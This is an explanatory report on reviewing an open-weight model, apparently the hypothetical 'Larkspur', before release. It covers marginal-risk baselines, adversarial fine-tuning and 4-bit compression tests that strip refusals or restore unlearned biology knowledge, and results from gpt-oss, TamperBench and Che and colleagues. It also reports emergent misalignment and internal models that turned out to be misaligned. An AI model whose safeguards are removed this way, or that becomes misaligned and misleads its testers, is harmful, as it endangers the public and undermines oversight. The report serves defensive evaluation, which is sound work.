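Suppose every company approves any model that adds less than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster. Ten releases that each add 0.8 points would all pass but together raise the chance by 8 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and finds that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use.

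Williams, Dreksler and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They found that, as of October 2025, the policies of at least six of the thirteen companies and laboratories with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to reduce safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts and find no meaningful increase in overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

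Williams, Dreksler and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models can have complementary strengths. The comparison with a competitor's model is even less valid for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

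Companies have an understandable reason to compare themselves with competitors. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says a fixed historical baseline could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also says a moving baseline can cause gradual "risk creep".

*Marginal risk is BS*, an online essay, objects more broadly to making marginal risk an accepted standard. It argues that with three to ten leading developers, one company's marginal risk should still be a tenth to a third of the total. A reader replied with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, with all three developers and 96% with only two, so the third adds just 3.2 percentage points. The example weakens the essay's arithmetic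 but strengthens its main objection, since each developer's marginal risk looks small only because the other two are so dangerous.

Larkspur's team can reduce the problem by recording two comparisons, one with technology from a fixed date, such as early 2023, and one with the best open-weight model available on the day of the review. The second comparison can help the team choose what to test first, but it shouldn't be the only reason to exclude a severe transformation, because Larkspur isn't safe just because another dangerous model is available.

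### Four rows from Larkspur's table

| Transformation | Match with Larkspur | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the filtered biology, then supplying relevant documents | Same kind of safeguard; the studied model was less than a quarter of the size | Ability; one group for the full combination, with related results from protein models | Test now |
| Compression to 4 bits weakens refusals | The company will publish a 4-bit copy; many studies used smaller models | Willingness; several groups, with conflicting results | Test if cheap |
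| A harness with better memory | The studied version uses features OpenAI designed for its own models | Ability at puzzles; no measure of hazard | Monitor |
| Compression to 4 bits restores forgotten text | No match, because the developers filtered the data instead | Recall of unlearned text; well supported for some methods | Exclude |

The biology row comes first because the attack is cheap, defeated every defence in the published tests and targets the safeguard Larkspur depends on most. A bad result could also change the decision to release the weights.

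Testing how compression affects refusals is less urgent for preventing deliberate misuse, since anyone with the weights can remove refusals more thoroughly by fine-tuning. But compression could affect ordinary users who download the 4-bit copy. The company has to make that copy anyway, so testing it takes the team little extra work.

The team can't apply the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores to Larkspur, but it can watch for an open version and test it if one appears. The last row stays in the table with the reason for its exclusion. The team must reconsider that row if Larkspur's developers later use unlearning to remove something the filter missed.

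### Why not multiply the scores?

Multiplying 1-to-5 ratings for severity, ease and strength of evidence can rank a less severe transformation above a more severe one. The biology attack might get 5 × 4 × 2 = 40, while accidental loss of refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, which several groups have documented, might get 2 × 5 × 5 = 50.

The scores look more precise than they are. If each rating could be off by one, the biology attack could score anywhere from 12 to 75 and the accidental loss from 16 to 75. The scale also understates differences in severity. If a 2 represents harm to ten people and a 5 represents harm to 100,000, the second is 10,000 times worse but gets a score only 2.5 times as high. Multiplying by strength of evidence also gives a dangerous transformation a low rank merely because few people have studied it.

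Experts disagree about how much developers should rely on numerical risk estimates. In comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommended that developers validate their estimates, but argued that they shouldn't decide whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a fixed limit on the probability and severity of harm. In MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, researchers who consider AI companies' safety plans inadequate ask the companies to quantify their beliefs so that others can criticise those beliefs. Both positions are reasonable if others can challenge the estimates and the estimates don't automatically determine whether a model is released.

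More careful methods begin with evidence about particular events. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts information from Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and asked them to estimate probabilities. The researchers describe the approach as promising but in need of improvement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates where possible, and then estimates what the models add. To check the expert review, its researchers deliberately falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. Larkspur's team could try the same check on whoever reviews its table.

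For ranking, the team can keep the ratings in separate columns and ask how wrong a guess would have to be to change the order. Suppose the mild transformation has a 95% chance of working on Larkspur and could harm ten people, while the severe one has an unknown chance *p* of working and could harm 100,000. Suppose also that the remaining steps to actual harm are 100 times less likely for the severe one. It still has the larger expected harm if

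*p* × 100,000 / 100 > 0.95 × 10

which is true when *p* is above about 1%. These inputs are guesses too, but the team now only has to decide whether the chance is clearly below 1%. That would be hard to defend when researchers have already defeated the same kind of safeguard in a smaller model.

The team would also learn more from testing the severe transformation than the mild one. Several groups have already found that the mild one works, and another test would probably confirm this, so the team can assume it works and plan for it. Before giving a frightening idea priority, the team should require at least one study that measured an effect and a specific reason to expect that effect in Larkspur.

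## How can a known transformation be tested on the model under review?

Reviewers can test a known transformation by applying it to a private copy of the new model and comparing the copy with the original. They need at least as much skill and money as the attacker they have in mind. If the modified copy is much more dangerous, the result is fairly conclusive. If it isn't, either the model resists the transformation or the reviewers applied it badly, and much of the work is finding out which.

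### Planning the test

Larkspur's team has 20 working days for the two tests it chose, the biology attack and the 4-bit compression. Both follow the same steps:

1. Write down the attacker, the harm, the budget and the results that would change the release decision.
2. Measure the original model's refusals, hazardous abilities and general abilities.
3. Make the change on an isolated copy.
4. Check that the change took effect.
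5. Repeat the measurements.
6. Run the same tests on the best models that people can already download.

The attacker's budget has to cover failed attempts. By the earlier estimate, one long training run on Larkspur would cost about $220, so an attacker with $10,000 could try about 45 different settings. A team that tried only one would be imitating a much poorer attacker. Results also depend on the attacker's skill. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes attackers by their technical ability, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. For example, a biologist who can't program would get different results from a programmer who knows no biology, even if both had $10,000.

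Before testing, the team writes down which results would be decisive, because a company that has already announced a release date will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

The team has to keep its biology questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, out of the training material. Otherwise the modified copy could memorise the answers, and the team would mistake memory for new ability. AISI's checklist covers this kind of leakage and also recommends a suitable baseline and a small pilot study.

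The modified copy may be the most dangerous version of Larkspur, so the team keeps it on machines with no outside connection, lets it search saved documents instead of the live web, and never publishes it.

### When a modification fails

If the team fine-tunes Larkspur on the missing biology and its score doesn't change, the model may be resistant to the training. But the learning rate may also have been too low, the training text poor, or the questions too hard to show a modest improvement.

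The team can rule out some of these explanations. If the copy predicts its training text no better than before, the training didn't work. The team can also run the procedure on a model for which researchers have already published a large effect. If it fails there too, the procedure is at fault.

Trying more settings helps as well. Suppose that 10% of reasonable settings would succeed against a vulnerable model. A single attempt would then fail 90% of the time, but the chance that 40 independent attempts all fail is

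0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

*TamperBench* ran 40 trials for each model and attack pair. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. With the most effective settings, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most damaging attack was usually training the model to comply with jailbreak-style prompts. The developers' own later training appeared to change how well models resisted attacks, but in opposite directions for the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so a result from one family does not reliably predict the result for the other.

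An attack can also appear to succeed when it has mainly damaged the model's abilities. *TamperBench* therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models scored high on harmfulness after losing much of the ability that would make their answers useful to an attacker.

An agent's test results also depend on how long the tester lets it work. AISI reports that raising the usual limits on computation changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, so a low score may reflect a low limit. In its protocol, AISI tells researchers to look for and fix glaring failures, such as an agent that can't operate its tools, and to report unsuccessful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them.

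METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns in its evaluation guide that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some of its failures as spurious. For example, a tester might discard a run because a tool crashed, even though the model's own bad command caused the crash. The guide also advises testers on how to allow for abilities they failed to elicit, or bring out. METR wrote its 2024 example protocol for risks from autonomous systems, but expects the advice on elicitation to help with any test of ability.

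### Can one attack predict the others?

No team can try every attack, so it helps to know which ones give similar results. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared 11 attacks on 65 models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous biology. All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers saved eight versions from each of eight unlearning methods and added one model that another group had released.

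Five of the attacks used only prompts. The other six tampered with the model by changing its parameters or its internal activity. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
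| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering brought back nearly all of the knowledge, although a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed it almost completely.

Very little training was needed to undo the unlearning. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but its model had trouble writing fluently and scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Models whose original training excluded the dangerous material, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, took far more training to break.

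Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help predict the effects of jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did. AISI then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the researchers could not access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, even from a model it does not plan to release for download. The private attack did better on the other five models, so the estimate is not a guaranteed maximum.

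Many of the attacks overlapped. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in their success, and hostile fine-tuning differed from the rest. A team with little time would therefore learn more from one attack of each type than from five similar prompts. Combining types also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. When the researchers used four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

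These findings come from one small base model, and 65 versions of it made with eight methods provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. In a separate experiment on models trained to refuse or comply, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. For Larkspur, the study is a good reason to include fine-tuning in the tests, but its results can't be used to predict the score.

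### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-120b is the most thorough published test of an open-weight model before release. They covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

They made one copy that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in each subject, with tools such as a web browser and a terminal. They compared these copies with three open-weight models and a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its framework at which a model could significantly increase existing threats of severe harm. o3 therefore served as model C described earlier, the well-studied model on the safe side of the line.

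In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. It scored below the experts' benchmark of 54% at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

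In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and trouble with tools. Other elicitation methods added no more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

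These explanations make the failure more convincing than a flat score alone would. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. If anything, this makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

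According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked several outside groups to criticise its method while it could still change it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. One recommendation was to add more training data that resembled the protocol test, because o3 had already beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests and the fourth might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI added some. METR also asked it to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability.

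OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked for one material change, removing a reference to an earlier draft, and METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

The main disagreement was over the threshold. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but can't tell how close it came to the High threshold.

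### Comparable tests in 2026

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In a 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests a necessary step and recommends that worst-case analysis also cover pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and other changes to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that nobody has settled how to do this rigorously.

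The simplest tests cost little. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, an expert reduced the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. The modified model reportedly kept nearly all its abilities. Working this quickly requires expertise, but a company that can build such a model employs people who have it.

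Developers won't always need to repeat the full test. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into content-classification models, it applied its earlier worst-case results to them, on the grounds that it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for dangerous abilities, since an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss. The argument gets weaker as attack methods improve, because the earlier results reflect the best methods of 2025.

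### What access do testers need?

Testers who can only send prompts will find only the bad behaviour those prompts trigger. Che and colleagues point out that the worst answer found this way is a lower bound on what the model can do. To test a change to the parameters, testers need the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service that doesn't block their training data.

Testers need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which the EU Code also mentions, and a description of the developer's safety measures. They can't try to restore knowledge of filtered subjects unless they know which subjects the developer removed from the training data. To test agents, they also need tools, enough computing power and full logs. They need the logs because a final score won't show whether a failure came from the model or the software.

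For its review of gpt-oss, METR initially received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests of a different modified model. Such documents are enough to criticise a method and suggest missing tests, but checking the results requires access to the model.

Having outsiders attack the model is worth the effort because developers have a reason to stop testing early, since a failed attack clears the way for release. The inventor of a defence also wants it to hold up. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps when other people attacked them.

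### Larkspur's refusals

The team gives the original Larkspur 200 harmful requests, and it answers 2. The 4-bit copy answers 58 of the same requests. The rates are 1% and 29%, a difference of 28 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/200 + 0.29 × 0.71/200) = 0.28 ± 0.064

or roughly 22 to 34 points. Chance in the selection of requests is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

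The interval assumes 200 independent requests. If the team had really written 40 requests and worded each in five ways, the answers within each group of five would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the sample would be worth only

200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67

independent requests, and the interval would widen to about 17 to 39 points. Grading errors are a separate problem that neither interval covers. In Kaya's study of compression, human labels tripled the estimate that an AI judge had produced. Someone on Larkspur's team should therefore read all 60 answers that the judge marked as harmful, and a sample of the others.

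The result shows that refusals have weakened, but not whether Larkspur has become more capable, because confident but useless instructions still count as a harmful answer. On 400 harmless biology questions, the original gets 35% right and the compressed copy 34%, so the copy seems to know no more than the original. Compression also adds no information that could have taught it more. The copy is still more hazardous under the earlier definition, which counts willingness as well as ability.

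The team compresses the model again with a different method and gets no harmful answers at all. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a model with that rate would produce a clean result about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05

A rate of 1.5% still matters against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one harmful answer. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the team would need to run about 3,000 requests without a harmful answer.

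### Larkspur's biology

For the biology attack, the team tests several versions to see where any improvement comes from. It uses the same 400 questions, which give each score a margin of error of about 5 points.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Larkspur as released | 35% |
| After equally long training on unrelated text | 35% |
| With refusals removed | 37% |
| With refusals removed, given relevant documents | 46% |
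| With refusals removed, trained on the missing biology | 51% |
| With refusals removed, trained and given documents | 58% |
| Best downloadable model, given the same treatment | 57% |

This time Larkspur has become more capable. Refusals account for at most a few points of the gain, and training on unrelated text did not raise the score, so the improvement comes from the biology content. The documents alone raised the score by 9 points, which matters because an attacker can supply documents without knowing how to train a model.

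The team trained 40 copies of the model, each with different settings, and kept the best. The highest score in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck. Even if all 40 copies had been equally capable, the highest score would have overstated their ability by about 5 points on average. The team therefore chose the best copy with one set of questions and measured it with another. The table gives the second result.

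### From results to a release decision

Before the tests, the company chose the two reference models from the earlier example, C on the safe side with a score of 40 and A on the dangerous side with 70. The modified Larkspur scored 58, between the two, so the tests don't settle whether it is dangerous.

| Finding after a strong attempt | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Hazard stays below a level that studies have shown to be acceptable | Release |
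| An ordinary change weakens refusals, but a better version of the change doesn't | Fix the problem, retest and release |
| Hazard reaches a level that nobody has studied | Restrict access while gathering evidence |
| Hazard reaches a level known to be dangerous | Withhold the weights; delay even a hosted version until its safeguards hold |

For compression, the company can publish the second 4-bit copy instead of the first.

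The biology result is harder to fix. Stricter filtering of the training data might help, but it would require retraining Larkspur, and Casper and colleagues note that developers may not discover a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

The best downloadable model scores 57 after the same treatment, which supports the argument that Larkspur, at 58, would add almost no risk. This comparison covers only marginal risk, so it doesn't show that a score of 58 is safe.

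In the meantime, the company could offer Larkspur as a hosted service with filters and monitoring. Casper and colleagues describe this kind of gradual release, in which a developer first gives access to a small group, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its plans. One stage can be a fine-tuning service, and they suggest that the developer would typically leave the training data unrestricted at that stage to see how people would misuse the open model. For Larkspur, the company should limit that stage to people it trusts, because it already knows that training on the missing biology works.

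While the hosted version runs, the company can commission an uplift study of the modified Larkspur. If novices do no better with the modified model than with the tools they already have, the company can publish the weights a few months later than planned.

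## What does a literature search miss, and when should it be repeated?

A literature search can't find effects that are undiscovered or unpublished. It can also miss published papers, and it will find little about combinations of modifications because few papers test two together. The recall estimates described earlier apply only to existing papers, so a search could find all of them and still miss a serious hazard.

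Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, provides a dated example of the first three gaps.

| Gap | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has discovered the effect | Emergent misalignment before November 2024 | Open-ended tests of modified models |
| The discoverers haven't published it | Emergent misalignment from November 2024 to February 2025 | Asking researchers, developers and government institutes |
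| The search didn't retrieve the paper | The February 2025 paper, for someone who searched abstracts only for "refusal" | More search terms, following citations |
| Nobody has tested the combination | Fine-tuning a filtered model and then supplying documents, before O'Brien and colleagues tried it | Testing selected pairs |

### What experts expected

Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found emergent misalignment by accident, according to an interview that Owain Evans, who leads its research, gave to Filan (2025). They had trained a model to write insecure code for another project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked it to rate its alignment from 0 to 100, it gave a much lower score than the original model did. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, wondered whether the rating was accurate and began asking unrelated questions, such as which historical figures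 the model would invite to dinner. Some answers were so shocking that Evans at first suspected the training had simply broken the model.

Before publishing, the group surveyed other researchers. The online essay *on emergent misalignment* quotes Evans's account of the method. Participants read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes the survey as pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan in advance.

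One survey about one discovery can't show how often experts fail to foresee such effects, and Evans called it "a little survey" when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. But participants had an easier task than a reviewer, who would have had to think of the idea rather than just judge it after somebody else had written it down.

After publication, some people claimed that the result was obvious. According to the essay, most of these claims are doubtful, but one commentator had earlier predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That prediction was right, but too vague to help a tester decide what to look for.

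### What could a search have found a month earlier?

A search in January 2025 would have found plenty of research on fine-tuning, including the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. Much of it would have led reviewers to count refusals, which was the wrong test for emergent misalignment because an affected model can still refuse most harmful requests.

The best clue was the low self-rating, which came from the group's earlier project on self-description. Under Larkspur's rules, a paper reporting it would probably have gone on the list of leads, because a self-rating measures neither ability nor willingness to cause harm. Someone who followed up with a few open-ended questions might have found the effect independently. Larkspur's team should set aside a day to try its strangest leads, even though most won't reveal a hazard.

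The team could also ask each modified copy of Larkspur to rate itself. This takes almost no effort, but the answers aren't reliable. In the same project, models trained to change their behaviour in response to a hidden trigger were generally more likely than others to report having one, but the version that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger was less likely to report it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable. Before training a model, they compared its internal activity on test questions with its activity on the training data. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set.

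Anyone with the right models could have calculated these distances in January 2025, but would have had no reason to connect them with misbehaviour. Li and colleagues established the connection using training sets that other researchers had already found to be harmful. Their method can help a reviewer choose questions about a training set already under suspicion, but it has not been shown to identify which harmless-looking sets deserve suspicion.

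### Unpublished results

About three months passed between the discovery of emergent misalignment and the paper. The average number of findings waiting for publication equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average delay:

waiting findings = *r* × *d*

If researchers discover two relevant effects a month (*r* = 2) and take three months to publish each one (*d* = 3), about six are known but unpublished at any time. Better search terms won't find them, which is another reason for Larkspur's team to write to active researchers.

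A literature search misses findings that are never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and one option it describes is a contract that lets the developer block publication. The developer would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work, so a reviewer would know that unpublished results may exist and whom to ask about them.

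People outside a company may also have trouble reporting what they find. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised flaws specific to AI. The companies tended to update their policies only after the problems had appeared in research papers and real incidents.

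Published papers may leave out failures. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment. Only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample was small and only one person assessed it, the study can't establish a rate for the whole field.

Developers can also overlook effects in models they use every day. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, and that these models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed. Companies use such models to test for dangerous abilities, and an unexpected tendency to mislead people could distort the results.

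### Small and old models

Academic researchers often study small open-weight models because they are cheap to train and researchers can inspect their internal activity. Li and colleagues published in August 2026 but used models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including three from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. Results from models of that size are more relevant to Larkspur than to the largest commercial models.

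A study of small models can miss an effect that appears mainly in stronger ones. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not understand why secretly giving an inexperienced user insecure code is harmful, so training on it changes them less. In his 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, he reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in earlier OpenAI models. He told Filan he recalled the rate of bad answers on the main questions rising from 20% to around 60%, though he wasn't sure of the exact figure.

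An experiment's design can also hide an effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Repeating a test doesn't help if every study misses the same effects, and Domingues and colleagues note that methods for measuring emergent misalignment had changed little since the first experiments. In its evidence table, Larkspur's team should mark a finding of "no effect" as provisional if it comes only from weaker models or from one training data format.

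### Which combinations deserve a test?

Suppose 12 of the roughly 20 rows in Larkspur's evidence table apply to the model. They form

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

pairs, or 132 if order matters. Even at one working day each, testing the 66 pairs would take more than three times as long as the team has for all its testing.

The order of two changes matters mainly when both affect the parameters. In the earlier rounding example, 4-bit compression erased the 3 that training had added to a parameter. If someone compresses the model first, they can add the 3 by fine-tuning and store it separately at full precision, so compression doesn't erase it.

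Adding documents or a terminal doesn't change the model's parameters, so the order of that step and fine-tuning doesn't matter. If four of the 12 changes are of this kind, order may matter only for the 28 pairs formed by the other eight. Testing those pairs in both orders and the remaining 38 pairs once each takes 28 × 2 + 38 = 94 tests.

That is still too many. To choose among them, the team can ask whether the combined effect is likely to differ from the sum of the separate effects:

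interaction = gain from both − gain from the first − gain from the second

In Larkspur's biology tests, supplying documents added 9 points, training added 14 and doing both added 21. The separate gains sum to 23, only 2 points more than the combined gain and well within the margin of error, so the separate tests predicted the combined result quite well.

They would fail badly if the harm required both changes. Suppose a copy without refusals can't carry out a cyberattack because it has no terminal, and the original refuses to try even when given one. Neither change alone produces a successful attack, but a copy with both might succeed 30% of the time. The team should therefore give priority to pairs in which each change removes a different obstacle. It should also include sequences that ordinary users often follow, such as fine-tuning a model and then compressing it. Pairing two methods of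 removing refusals is a poor choice, because once the first has worked, few refusals remain for the second to remove. The team can also drop any pair whose combined cost exceeds the attacker's budget.

A quicker check is to apply several compatible changes to one copy. Six changes make 15 pairs, so a low score for that copy is some evidence that none of the 15 is very dangerous. The check could still miss a dangerous pair, because one change can hide the effect of another. For example, heavy compression might damage the ability that fine-tuning had added.

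### Testing the search on past releases

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a literature search predicts the ways in which people will later make a model more dangerous. One could run such a test on models that developers have already released:

1. Choose past releases by a fixed rule, such as every open-weight model above a certain size from 2024.
2. For each one, hide all papers that appeared after its release date.
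3. Have a team search the remaining papers and list the transformations it would test.
4. Compare the list with the hazardous transformations that researchers demonstrated on that model over the next year.

Suppose researchers later demonstrated ten hazardous modifications of a released system, and the search had listed six of them, a hit rate of 60%. The four misses need separate explanations. If the search failed to retrieve an existing paper on one of them, better search terms could have raised the rate to 70%. If another combined two listed changes, a rule for testing pairs could have raised it further, to 80%. If the last two depended on effects nobody had discovered by the release date, no search before release could have found them.

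The test should also record how many listed transformations had no effect, since a team could get a perfect hit rate by listing everything. A useful comparison is a list that an experienced tester writes from memory in an hour. If that list does as well, the two-week search isn't worth the time.

Hindsight could bias the test. Someone who remembers a famous failure may choose that model, or include search terms that became common only afterwards. Search engines may rank an old paper highly because later discoveries made it famous. Authors may have revised their preprints, so the team needs the version available on the release date. An AI tool trained on later papers can reveal their findings even if the team hides those papers from it.

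The list of later discoveries is biased as well. Researchers tend to test attacks they have read about, so a literature search will seem to predict their results well even if it misses dangers nobody has investigated.

People who don't know the later results should run the search, using AI tools whose training ended before the release date. Making predictions about current models is slower but less prone to hindsight bias. Larkspur's team could store a dated copy of its evidence table and compare it with published research a year later. This would take almost no work, although the team could learn little from one release until other companies did the same.

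### Should the team publish its table?

A public table could show people who build on Larkspur which changes weaken its refusals. It could also save about two weeks of work for the next reviewer, but also for an attacker.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the decision to publish depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, who can use it, and whether defenders have a fix that will reach the people who need it. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the manufacturer can distribute a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, where there may be no adequate fix.

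By these criteria, the team should publish its finding that one 4-bit copy of Larkspur no longer refuses many of the requests the original refused. Ordinary users can avoid the problem by choosing another copy, and a determined attacker would gain little from the finding. The biology attack is a harder case because no known defence stops it once someone has the weights.

The main difficulty with this approach is guessing what attackers would discover on their own. Evans told Filan that emergent misalignment wasn't especially hard to discover and might even have been demonstrable in the original GPT-4. Yet nobody seems to have noticed it for more than a year after that model's release, so attackers won't necessarily find an effect just because it is easy to produce.

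One compromise is to publish the result but withhold the method. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results and giving detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Releasing the exact prompts could make misuse easier, and could spoil the test if developers trained their models on them. But a reviewer without access knows only that the attack exists and can't try it on a new model.

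Navaie proposes rules to stop researchers from using safety as an excuse for secrecy. A committee with at least one outside expert would have to specify who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do and when to reconsider withholding it. A public log would record what kinds of material researchers withheld and who approved the decision, and others could appeal. This would make withheld findings partly searchable, because a reviewer could find the log entry and request access. But small research groups may struggle to assemble a committee, and an entry could tell attackers where to look.

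Researchers can also delay publication. *Position* (2025), a paper on how AI safety work can learn from failures, describes the usual practice in computer security, where researchers warn the affected company privately, allow a short period for repairs and then publish. This works for a hosted model, but once weights have been downloaded, the delay only gives the developer time to prepare a safer version.

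Sharing results privately among developers and government institutes would preserve more detail. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured publishing general lessons and reserving sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks, since companies may fear that their reports will be used against them in court. Such protection would have to be narrow, or a careless company could avoid liability for a danger by reporting it. Private sharing also excludes many university researchers and small developers, including people who modify open-weight models.

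An institute could help those outsiders without revealing its files. A developer would send a description of its model and planned tests, and the institute would reply only that the plan omitted something important or that the institute had nothing to add. Someone could still infer some of what the files contain by sending hundreds of slightly different plans, so the institute would have to check who was asking and limit the number of requests.

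### When to search again

Larkspur's team has already set up weekly alerts and a repeat search on day 36. If relevant papers appear independently at an average rate of *r* per week, the chance of at least one new paper in *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−*r* × *t*)

If relevant papers appear at an average rate of one every two weeks, the chance of at least one new paper in the six and a half weeks between the first search and the repeat is about 96%. The chance is still 39% for a single week, so someone should check the alerts again on the morning of release.

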